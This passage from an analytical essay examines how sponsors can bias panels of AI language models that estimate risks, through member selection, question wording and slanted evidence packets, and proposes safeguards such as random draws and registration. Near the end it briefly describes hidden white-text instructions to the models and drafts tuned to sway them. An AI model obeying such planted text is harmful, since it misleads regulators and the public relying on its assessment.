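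A stronger reply is that selection is easier to detect in a panel than in a single run. A developer who chose five of 20 assessors without knowing their answers would pick the five lowest only once in 15,504 times, and five from the lower half only about once in 62. A critic who runs all 20 can therefore find serious evidence of selection in one report, but would need several reports if each used a single assessor. The critic and the developer would first have to agree on which 20 assessors were eligible, however, and the developer could dispute any that gave a high answer.

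The developer could also disguise its selection, particularly if the pooling rule is the median. It could seat the three lowest assessors and the two highest, with pretest answers of about 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.1%, 14% and 19%. The panel would look balanced, or even tilted toward high estimates, but its median would still be 2.1%. This selection is less reliable for the developer, because the median is now the highest of the three low answers, and any of the three may come out higher in the registered run. With a single pretest run per assessor, the expected median would be about 3.6%. Reporting the arithmetic mean next to the median would expose the selection, since the mean is 7.6%.

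Defenders can also propose that sponsors use one panel for many cases, so that nobody can tailor it to each one. A panel that a developer chose for its low estimates about cyberattacks might give high estimates about fraud. If the developer later wanted a high estimate about cyberattacks, say for a competitor's product, the panel's low estimates would work against the developer.

How much this helps depends, again, on how long leans last. Let ρ be the share of the variance in assessors' answers that carries over from one question to the next. If the developer pretests on q questions and picks the assessors with the lowest averages, the share of the full shift that it keeps on each question is

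√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/q)

With one question this equals 1, and the estimate is 2.0%. With ten questions and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.44, and the average estimate rises to 3.3%. If ρ is instead 0.5, roughly the value that the OptimismBench results suggest, it is 0.74, and the average estimate is only 2.5%. Reusing a panel is therefore a good safeguard if assessors' answers depend mainly on the particular question, but if they depend mainly on leanings that persist across questions, reuse slants every case in much the same way.

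Strong leans help a sponsor predict the models' answers from similar questions, and they weaken the protection offered by reusing the same panel across cases. If leans are weak, reusing a panel and keeping the real question secret until registration both work well. A sponsor that can pretest the real question and choose a new panel for each case doesn't need to rely on leans.

A reused panel cannot stay the same for long, either. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider stopped offering one of the 12 models between the Portuguese essays and the English ones, leaving him without English results for it. Whoever replaces a missing member already knows how the others have answered, and swapping a single assessor can move the median. If the replacement is a newer version of the same model, the sponsor has less choice, but the panel's lean may still change, given the shifts in severity that Sunkavalli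 measured.

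## Who should choose the members, and by what procedure?

In the invented example, a sponsor that chooses its own panel can lower the expected estimate from 5% to about 2%. The table compares five ways of limiting that choice.

| Procedure | What it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body picks the members | The sponsor's choice of members | The body's own preferences, and pressure on it |
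| Each side names some members and a neutral party names the rest | One side's control of the panel | The neutral party's choice, which may decide the result |
| A random draw from a public list | Everyone's choice of members | Luck, and the rules for entering the list |
| One standing panel serves all sponsors | Choosing a panel to suit each case | The panel's lean, which affects every case |
| Every eligible assessor runs | The choice of members and the luck of the draw | The entry rules, and the cost |

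### Letting other people choose

If a regulator names the five members, the developer can no longer pick those that give low estimates. But the regulator can also run pretests, and it may have its own preferred answers. A regulator that fears blame for an accident might choose alarmist assessors, while one under pressure to support a national industry might choose assessors that give low estimates.

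Credit ratings show how a sponsor's choice of assessor can matter and how hard it is to take that choice away. A bank that issues a mortgage-backed security chooses and pays the agency that rates it, so it can sound out several agencies and hire the most generous. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to such securities. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission reported in 2012 but did not introduce the board.

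Assigning rating agencies to issuers might not have prevented the worst errors. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had all underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an assigned agency would probably have made the same mistake. The parallel with AI panels is imperfect because an agency may inflate a rating to win the issuer's next contract. A language model has no such motive, although the company that makes it may have one.

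In international arbitration, each party usually appoints one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators or an outside institution select a third to preside. In 2011 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and states, and found that nearly all of the 34 dissenting opinions came from the losing party's appointee. The dissenters may have been loyal to the party that appointed them, or parties may appoint people who already share their views. Only the second explanation applies to AI assessors, since a model need not be told who nominated it.

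Suppose the developer names the two lowest of the 20 assessors and a campaign group names the two highest. These four members' answers are about 1.2%, 1.7%, 14% and 19%. A neutral party then names the fifth member without knowing its answer. Unless that answer is extreme, it is the median, so the panel is no more precise than a single assessor, and its estimate falls between 2.3% and 10.5% about two thirds of the time. If the neutral party instead names three members of a panel of seven, that range narrows to between 3.0% and 8.3%, but the four partisan members still cancel out and add almost no precision.

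Averaging the log-odds would give the neutral member less influence, but it would favor whichever side searched through more assessors. If the developer picked its two members from 100 assessors and the campaign group picked from 20, the expected estimate would fall to about 4.0%. Assessors that answer separately also cannot persuade one another, as human arbitrators can. Many risk assessments have no obvious opposing party to name the other members.

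### Drawing the members at random

A random draw takes the choice of members away from everyone. The difficulty is to prove that it was random and that nobody repeated it until they liked the result. One way is to use a public random number that does not exist until after the sponsor has locked the question:

1. An organisation other than the sponsor publishes a list of eligible assessors, with their exact versions, prompts and settings.
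2. The sponsor registers the question, the evidence packet, the pooling rule and the number of seats. Neither these nor the list can change afterwards.
3. The registration names a future random number that neither side controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a new one every minute, so the registration could specify the number for noon on the following Friday.
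4. Once the number is out, a program joins it to each entry on the list and computes a hash of the result. Sorting the entries by their hashes puts them in an order that nobody could have predicted.
5. The first five entries are the panel. If a provider has withdrawn one of them, the sixth takes its place.
6. The panel runs once, and every answer becomes public.

Anyone can repeat the fourth step to check that the published panel is correct. The order of the steps matters because a sponsor that knew the random number before locking the question could work out its panel and change the question to suit it. If the sponsor could still edit the list, it could keep making small edits to an entry, such as adding a comma, until the new hash qualified that entry for the panel.

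A random draw is preferable even to a simple rule that looks just as neutral, such as alphabetical order, because the rule can still shift the result. Chetlapalli and colleagues tested this for a smaller choice, how to break ties between their models' answers. Compared with breaking ties at random, alphabetical order lowered the average score by 0.022 and reverse alphabetical order raised it by 0.010. Neither order has anything to do with which answer is right, and someone who knew the results could have defended either. Chetlapalli and colleagues concluded that random choice was the best default, because readers do not have to take it on trust.

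If the pooling rule averages the log-odds, random panels of five in the invented example have an average estimate of 5%, the centre of the eligible set. Choosing panels at random therefore removes all bias relative to that set, but not an error that every assessor shares. A single panel can still miss the centre by chance, and about two thirds of panels would give an estimate between 3.7% and 6.7%.

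Part of that luck can be avoided by giving each of the five models one seat and drawing only its prompt at random, which narrows the range to between 4.0% and 6.2%. The registry must also prevent repeat draws, because a developer that could draw ten panels and publish only the lowest estimate would expect to report about 3.2%.

### Does the dispute end or move to the entry rules?

If panel members are drawn at random from a list, a sponsor that wants a low estimate will argue about which models are on the list. A similar problem arose with patent cases in the United States. Most federal district courts assign cases to judges at random, but plaintiffs can often choose where to file, and so which judges might get the case. Waco, in the Western District of Texas, had a single federal judge, who welcomed patent cases, and by 2021 he was receiving nearly a quarter of all new patent cases in the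 country. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's patent cases be distributed at random among 12 judges. The following year the Eastern District of Texas received more patent cases than any other district, which suggests that some plaintiffs had looked for another favourable court.

The parallel with courts fails because a sponsor can do two things that a plaintiff cannot, and both make AI panels harder to protect. It can pretest every assessor on the list, and it can create more assessors of the kind it likes by rewording a prompt. If it added ten harmless rewordings of whichever of the 20 assessors gave the lowest estimate, and they all gave the same answer as the original, a random draw from the 30 would have an expected estimate of 3.1%. Drawing the model first and the prompt second largely prevents this, because adding rewordings then does not raise the chance that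 their model is drawn.

Excluding assessors lowers the estimate less than picking them does. If the entry rules kept out the two assessors with the highest answers out of the 20, the expected estimate would fall only to 4.4%. Keeping out the highest five would lower it to 3.7%, and the highest ten to 2.8%. A rule also has to apply to a whole class of assessors, such as models above a certain price, so it will usually remove some low answers along with the high ones.

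Suppose the sponsor can choose among four sets of entry rules, each of which admits 15 of the 20 assessors and is unrelated to their answers. The centres of such groups differ little, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 in log-odds, so even the lowest of the four centres is close to the centre of all 20. The table compares this choice with those considered earlier.

| What the sponsor chooses | Expected shift in log-odds | Expected estimate |
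|---|---|---|
| The answer it publishes, from 20 | 1.49 | 1.2% |
| The five members of the panel | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| One of four criteria that each select five members | 0.32 | 3.7% |
| One of four sets of entry rules, followed by a random draw | 0.11 | 4.5% |
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0% |

A sponsor that chooses the entry rules can therefore still distort the result, but only by about 7% as much as if it chose the answer. This distortion would be larger if the sponsor could write its own rules after a pretest, and smaller if someone else had written them long before the case arose. Thomas and colleagues propose one way to write rules before anyone can know whom they favour, in which the researcher registers criteria for models that do not yet exist.

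### One panel for everyone

With random draws, two developers may be judged by different assessors. A standing panel avoids this problem. If the same five assessors judge every developer, a bias in the panel shifts all the estimates in the same direction. Suppose the panel's answers are 0.3 too low in log-odds. Systems with risks of 5% and 10% would then get estimates of about 3.8% and 7.6%. The comparison between them would still be roughly right, but if a regulator's limit were 4%, the first system would wrongly pass.

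A standing panel therefore suits rankings better than it suits fixed limits. It also gives every sponsor time to learn what the panel responds to and tailor its documents to that. Redrawing the panel at random once a year would limit this, and all developers assessed in the same year would still face the same members.

### Running every eligible assessor

A random draw is unnecessary if every model on the list can be run. Nobody then has to choose members from the list, and the result doesn't depend on which ones happen to be drawn. This is usually affordable for a single question. At the prices assumed earlier for a long evidence packet, running 25 models ten times on each of four prompts would cost about $850. A risk model that needs a thousand such estimates would cost about $850,000, which makes a random draw attractive.

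Choosing members at random need not reduce accuracy much. On the BTF-v3 forecasting questions that Chetlapalli and colleagues used, random panels of three models, one from each group of similar models, averaged 77.1% or 79.8% accuracy, depending on the grouping. All 25 models together reached 80.0%, at nearly nine times the cost.

Social scientists have done the most to develop the idea of running everything, which they call *multiverse analysis* or *specification curve*. The researcher runs every defensible combination of choices on a data set and reports all the results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, include an analysis if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not repeat another. They plot the results in order and mark the choices behind each one underneath, so readers can see which choices affect the results.

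Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each objecting to particular choices in the original analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates of the effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 supported the original finding. Readers could see that the finding was fragile without deciding which critics were right.

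The equivalent for a risk panel is to show all 20 answers in order, with the median as the headline figure, so that readers can see where any answer the developer quotes ranks.

### The objection that someone picks the set

Thomas and colleagues do not think such reports protect against shopping. The researcher still decides which checks to run and which to report, and agreement among the chosen checks does not show whether the others would agree.

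Research on language models lends this objection some support. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same strategic character to the models in a plain paragraph or a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between formats was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone who tested only DeepSeek could honestly report that the format made almost no difference.

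Ye and colleagues accept that no study can check everything, so they advise researchers to start with the choices most likely to affect the claim, test several models and state what they left unchecked. This is sensible advice for an honest researcher, but a sponsor could follow it and still choose the checks that suit its interests.

Even without a sponsor, people disagree about what belongs in the set. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other doubted some of the first team's choices, made its own, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

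Adding analyses can make matters worse. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) points out that five choices with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is better for every choice, only one combination, or 3% of the set, is fully sound. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of such a set looks authoritative because the set is large, but it mostly reflects poor analyses. A sponsor could likewise outnumber five careful assessors with dozens of weak ones. This is a reason for entry rules to set a minimum standard as well as to prevent exclusions.

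The best reply combines several safeguards. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of analyses in advance and drawing a random sample if the set is too large to run. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that a researcher can selectively add or omit analyses, and proposes having a wider group draw up the list. If outsiders write the list and the sponsor registers it before any answers exist, the sponsor no longer picks the checks.

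Publishing every answer also makes disputes over the choice of assessors easier to settle. Simonsohn and colleagues argue that their method separates disagreement about which analyses are valid from selective reporting among analyses that both sides accept. A critic who thinks the list omitted five good assessors can run them and recompute the median. Even if all five gave very high answers, the median in the invented example would rise only from 5% to 6.3%. Thomas and colleagues are right that results from the chosen set don't limit what results outside it could be, but an omission has to be large to change the median much.

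Rohrer and colleagues also warn that if 15 of 20 assessors put the risk below 8%, this does not mean there is a 75% probability that it is below 8%. Some assessors deserve more trust than others, and those that share a model partly repeat one another.

### Few providers, and models that judge their own makers

Many of the models on a list can come from the same few companies. The 25 models that Chetlapalli and colleagues tested came from 12 developers, with four from Google, one from xAI and two from each of the others. A random draw of five of these models would have a 46% chance of including at least two from the same developer. Drawing five developers first, and then one model from each, avoids this.

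Some of those developers will also sponsor assessments. If OpenAI commissioned an assessment of its own system, a random panel of five from that list would include an OpenAI model 37% of the time. That model might have learned OpenAI's view of its own products, and OpenAI could train a later version to give reassuring answers. Excluding the sponsor's models is easy and barely narrows the choice when 11 other developers remain.

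Rivals' models are harder to deal with, because a competitor might gain from a high estimate while the whole industry might gain from low ones. Excluding every company with a commercial interest in AI would leave almost no capable models. An independent body could instead test for favouritism by giving each candidate the same documents under different company names. A candidate whose estimate fell whenever its own maker's name appeared would fail. The test would not detect bias arising from an interest that all the developers share.

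When a provider withdraws a model, replacing it can shift the estimate, even if the replacement comes from the random order. Models with open weights, whose files anyone can download, mostly avoid this problem because the registry can store a copy and run it for as long as needed. Seventeen of the 25 models had open weights. Together they cost less than half as much as the full panel and were right on 79% of the BTF-v3 questions, compared with 80% for all 25, a difference of one question in 100.

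A list limited to open models would also have excluded every OpenAI and Anthropic model in that study, so neither company's models could have judged their maker. But a sponsor can pretest open models on its own computers as often as it likes, and no provider would have a record of it.

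## Can the wording of the question and the evidence supplied still steer the panel?

If an independent body lists the assessors and the panel is drawn from that list at random, the sponsor cannot choose the members. But the sponsor may still write the question and assemble the evidence packet. Every member receives the same question and packet, so pooling their estimates cannot average out a slant in either.

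### Why a common shift survives pooling

Let Lᵢ be the log-odds that member i would give with a neutral question and packet. Suppose that the sponsor's version adds the same amount b to every member's answer. Then

average of (Lᵢ + b) = (average of Lᵢ) + b

The median moves by b too, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves their order unchanged. If b is −1, the pooled estimate in the invented example falls from 5% to 1.9%, whatever the panel's size. The developer could lower the estimate about as far by choosing all five members for their low answers. The spread of the answers also stays the same, so readers can't detect the slant even when all the answers are published.

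Panel members react to a wording by different amounts. Member i's reaction is b + dᵢ, where b is the average reaction across the eligible set and dᵢ is the member's deviation from that average. Pooling reduces the effect of the deviations but does not reduce b.

Even in a very large panel, every model can be given the same wording. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) took a question from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and asked 241 language models how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%. Their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their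 explanations, and Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements.

His prompt also gave every model a list of four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The list may have raised the estimates by making catastrophe easier to imagine, or it may have had no effect. Kauk acknowledges that he used only one wording, so we can't tell which from the agreement among 241 models.

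### Wordings that change the event

Some choices of wording change which event the panel is asked about. The panel may then answer accurately, but readers will be misled if they take its figure as the answer to a broader question. In the table, the true answer to the broader question is always 5%, and the assumptions are invented.

| Choice | Broad version | Narrow version | Assumption | Correct answer to the narrow version |
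|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | The system causes the harm | A regulator also names the system as the main cause | Regulators do this for one incident in four | 1.3% |
| Threshold | Damage above $10 million | Damage above $100 million | One incident in ten is that large | 0.5% |
| Time span | 12 months | The first month | The risk is constant | 0.4% |
| Condition | None | "Given that the safeguards work" | They work with 90% probability; the risk is 1% if they do and 41% if they don't | 1% |

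The developer could defend any of the narrow versions. For example, a regulator's finding is easier to verify than a causal claim, and a high threshold excludes trivial cases. The condition about safeguards is the most misleading of the four, because 82% of the risk in this example comes from the safeguards failing. A campaign group could also word the question to get a higher estimate, for example by asking about the chance of an incident over five years, which is 23% if the risk stays constant.

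A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but people sometimes answer as if it were. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. One covered any such outcome from AI advances, another covered only those caused by human inability to control AI, and the third covered only those within 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for one of the narrower ones. The difference may mean little, because people tend to give round numbers and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, naming a specific cause may make an outcome seem more likely.

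Sometimes the published figure doesn't match the question that people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to a panel of experts and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched each scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report initially presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the report after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also criticised the question for making respondents choose among three scenarios.

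A developer could make the same substitution. If an incident has a 5% chance of happening, and 60% of reviewers would recognise it as one, the expected share of reviewers reporting an incident is 3%. The developer could publish 3% as the risk instead of 5%.

### Wordings that should make no difference

Other choices change the answers even though the event stays the same, or nearly the same. The best-known example comes from the AI Impacts surveys. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than the point when machines can do every task.

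AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task by 2042. They gave the same chance that machines would do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later. The survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large, but they think the different definitions and question formats contribute to it.

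Earlier editions had similar gaps. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation 122 years away, 77 years after the date by which AI could do every task. In 2023, the 2,778 researchers surveyed gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for full automation. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites this gap as a sign that the experts weren't thinking carefully. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the date for every task became 19 years earlier. The choice between two nearly equivalent questions therefore changed the forecast about three times as much as eight years of developments in AI.

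**Positive or negative phrasing.** Language models may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that their 12 models' high forecasts resemble acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes regardless of the content. Their evidence is weak because they asked each question in only one direction. Only 14 of the 31 events happened, but if the events were independent and each had a 57% chance, the models' average forecast, 14 or fewer would still happen about 12% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama provide stronger evidence. They tested opposite outcomes, and most of their models gave the two outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

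Suppose the developer's panel answers 7% when asked for the chance of an incident within a year, but 97% when asked for the chance of a year without one. The developer can publish a risk of 3% instead of 7% by registering the second question.

**Reference class.** The question may also suggest a group of past cases to start from. Perhaps one in 1,000 software releases has led to a comparable incident, but one in ten releases of AI agents with access to company networks has. Both rates could be accurate. If each member moves its log-odds halfway towards the suggested rate, the pooled estimate is 0.7% with the software rate and 7.1% with the AI agent rate.

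An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts, told them the human crowd's median and let them revise. The further a model's first forecast was from the human median, the more the model changed it (the correlations were 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2). The human median was informative, and revising improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have ignored an uninformative number.

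A developer could put its own internal estimate of 1% in the packet, describe it as the work of experienced engineers and expect some members to move towards it. The panel might also appear more certain. GPT-4 narrowed its range from 17.8 to 14.2 points on average when the human figure fell within its original range. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* claims that some models copy market forecasts that appear in their prompts. Good Judgment is a commercial forecasting firm whose human forecasters compete with such models, so it has an interest in the comparison. If most members copied the developer's 1%, the median would be 1% whatever the size of the panel.

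### Answer formats for very small risks

A public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament on existential risks showed that a question's format can strongly affect the answers. When 912 college graduates gave percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

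The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered. The examples may have anchored people's answers, and percentages may also do so by drawing people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who had often already formed a view, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

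AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own surveys. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but wanted to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so the effect does not easily explain a median of 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one such experiment, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. These are reasonable arguments about AI researchers, but they leave open which format is best for a risk of one in 10,000. The institute listed better ways to elicit low probabilities as a research topic in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

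Language models may not react as strongly as the graduates did, but a developer could run its candidates in both formats for a few dollars and register whichever format gave the lower estimate. It could defend "1 in X" by saying, correctly, that percentages are awkward for small risks.

### Slanting the evidence packet

A packet can be misleading without containing a false statement. Suppose that eight test reports bear on the developer's system. Four of them each multiply the odds of an incident by 1.5, and the other four each divide the odds by 1.5. A panel that reads all eight reports estimates a 5% chance of an incident. That estimate falls to 2.3% if the developer leaves out two of the worrying reports, and to 1.0% if it leaves out all four. The panel members will also cite the same reassuring reports in their reasoning, which a reader could mistake for independent confirmation.

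The order of the documents may also matter. List order affected which datasets Agent Laboratory chose. If the developer's packet opens with the successful tests, panel members may treat the failures as exceptions.

An easy solution is to shuffle the documents separately for each member and each run. The effect of the order then differs between answers, so it becomes part of dᵢ instead of b, and pooling reduces it. The same approach works for any detail that can vary without changing the evidence, such as the order of the arguments on each side.

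Tone is harder to randomise. "The system tried to obtain passwords in 3 of 1,000 tests" and "the system respected its limits in 99.7% of tests" can describe the same result. According to the second-hand account mentioned earlier, coding agents gave far more favourable verdicts when the wording invited confirmation. A registry could require a standard form listing the number of tests, the number of failures and a description of each failure, and could exclude the developer's commentary from the packet.

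A developer that knows the panel's members can also tune its text to them. Suppose that each accurate draft of the packet shifts every member's log-odds by the same amount, and that this amount varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the developer tries 20 drafts on the panel and submits the one with the lowest estimate, it can expect an estimate of about 2.9%. Pooling makes this search easier because it averages out random variation between runs. That variation has a standard deviation of 0.42 for a single run, enough to hide most differences between drafts, but only 0.06 for the average of ten runs from each of five members.

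By testing many drafts on language models, a developer could find phrases that lead the models to assess a document more favorably for reasons no human reader would notice. A dishonest developer could also hide instructions to the models in a document, for example in white text on a white page. Converting every document to plain text and publishing exactly what the models received would expose hidden instructions, but it wouldn't reveal that an ordinary-looking paragraph was chosen from 20 drafts because the models rated it most favorably.

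### Should the panel be public or secret?

Publishing the panel early lets outsiders check its members and confirm that nobody has replaced them, but it also gives the developer time to tune the packet to those models. Good Judgment describes a similar problem with ForecastBench, arguing that model developers now know what kinds of questions to expect and how they will be resolved, and so can train their models for them.

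Keeping the panel secret until the developer has submitted its packet prevents direct tuning, but readers must then trust whoever holds the secret. The organiser can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the members' names at the start and the names themselves at the end. The hashed file must also contain a long random string, because otherwise a developer could hash all 15,504 possible panels of five from a list of 20 and see which one matched.

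If the same panel serves every developer, its members stay secret for only one case, because they become known when the first results appear. The random draw described earlier avoids this, since the list of possible assessors is public but nobody knows which ones are on the panel until after the packet is locked. The developer can still tune its text on the whole list or on other models. If half of the variance in a draft's effect is common to all models, choosing the best of 20 drafts on a different panel would lower the expected estimate to 3.8% instead of 2.9%.

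### Who writes the question, and how many versions?

Having an independent author write the question prevents the sponsor from choosing wording to get the result it wants, but the wording still affects the estimate. AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to explain aloud how they interpret them, and it still gets dates 56 years apart depending on the wording. A regulator could set one question for all developers, with a fixed threshold and time span and no condition about safeguards. Any remaining bias from the wording would then affect every developer's estimate, as a standing panel's bias does.

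Another remedy is to register several wordings and pool the answers. Suppose that defensible wordings of the same event shift the panel's log-odds around a central estimate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring all other variation, a single wording chosen at random gives an estimate between 3.1% and 8.0% about two thirds of the time, and the average of four gives one between 3.9% and 6.3%. Pooling doesn't help if the sponsor picks all four wordings.

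Opposite phrasings are safer because they come in pairs. If p is the answer for an incident and q the answer for no incident, the combined estimate is

(p + 1 − q) / 2

If a model's tendency to agree raises both answers by the same amount, the effect cancels out. For example, if the model gives 7% for "incident" and 97% for "no incident", the estimate is 5%, the average of 7% and 3%. The correction is less reliable for very small risks, because an answer of 99.9% for "no incident" can hardly be raised further.

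Pooling makes sense only when the wordings describe the same event and the answers are reasonably close. The average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1% on the probability scale and about 1 in 38,000 on the log-odds scale, and neither figure means much. When the gap is that wide, the panel should publish a separate estimate for each wording. A range also avoids false precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests that readers who need a simple summary of the AI Impacts surveys use a range of dates for full automation, from 2048 to 2103, rather than a single median year.

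### An opposing party's packet

A critic could supply a second packet. In the example with eight test reports, the panel answers 2.3% when given the developer's packet, which leaves out two worrying reports, and 10.6% when given a campaign group's packet, which leaves out two reassuring ones. Given both packets together, the panel has all eight reports and answers 5%. Running the panel on each packet separately is also useful, because the gap between 2.3% and 10.6% shows how much the choice of evidence matters. Both sides need the same length limit, or the better-funded one could submit so much material that the other's documents have little effect on the answer.

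This works only if the critic can obtain the missing reports. Most tests of an unreleased AI system take place inside the company that built it. If the two worrying reports exist only on the developer's servers, the combined packet contains the same six reports as the developer's packet, and the panel still answers 2.3%. The developer would have to register each safety test before running it and give the critic every result.

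## Can splitting the question into steps still steer the panel?

Even with a neutral question and a complete packet, someone has to decide whether the panel answers the question whole or in parts. Risk analysts often split a question because a rare harm has no track record but some of the steps leading to it do. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein warned that such analyses look objective even though someone chooses their structure by "educated intuition". A sponsor that chooses the structure may be able to steer the result.

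### Chains of conditions and lists of routes

A chain is a series of conditions that must all hold for the harm to occur. In the invented example, the developer's system might have to meet a situation that tests its safeguards (50%), the safeguards would have to fail in that situation (25%), and the failure would have to cause serious damage before anyone intervened (40%). Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so they multiply:

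P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 5%

A list of routes gives separate ways the harm could happen, such as misuse by a customer (2%), theft of the system (1%) and an error by the system itself (2%). If no two routes can occur together, their probabilities add up to 5% again.

Both formulas follow from the rules of probability. An assessor is *coherent* if its answers obey those rules, so a coherent assessor's answers give the same figure under either formula as when it is asked directly. If every panel member were coherent, the sponsor would gain nothing by choosing how to split the question.

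Small errors in the steps can compound into a large error in the overall estimate. Multiplying six steps at 90% each gives 53%, while lowering each step to 80% gives 26%. The table shows how far the estimate moves from a true risk of 5% when every step has the same error.

| Number of parts | Chain, each step a tenth too low | Chain, each step a fifth too low | List, each route half a point too high |
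|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 10% |

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes can make an event look very likely. Unlike in a chain, however, a proportional error doesn't grow with the number of routes. If every route is a tenth too high, so is the sum. Long lists inflate the total when assessors add a similar amount to every route, for instance because they never go below 1%. Ten routes with a true risk of 0.5% each would then add up to 10% instead of 5%.

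### Pooling before or after multiplying

A panel that answers in steps can pool the answers to each step and multiply the results, or it can multiply each member's answers and then pool the products. The two orders can give very different estimates. Suppose three assessors each estimate the two steps of a chain.

| | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
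| Assessor B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Assessor C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% |

Multiplying the median estimates for each step gives 25%, while the median of the three assessors' products is 9%. Assessors A and C each rate one step as a strong barrier to the harm and differ only on which step. Taking the median of each step first hides that two of the three assessors rate the harm as unlikely.

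Averaging has the same problem. Multiplying the average ratings for the two steps gives 25%, but averaging each assessor's product gives 14%. The difference equals the covariance of the two steps, which is negative here because the assessors who rate one step high rate the other low. If the same assessors rated both steps high, multiplying the averages would understate the average of the products.

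It is usually better to multiply each assessor's answers across the steps before pooling, because an assessor's answer to a later step depends on what it assumes about the earlier ones. Pooling each step first makes sense if different assessors answer different steps, since no assessor has then answered every step.

### What people leave out of a fault tree

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the layout of a risk analysis affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing.

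Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 47%, but they gave it 14%. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have given "other" 61%, but they gave it 23%. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only somewhat better. They gave "other" about 22% when they should have given it 44%.

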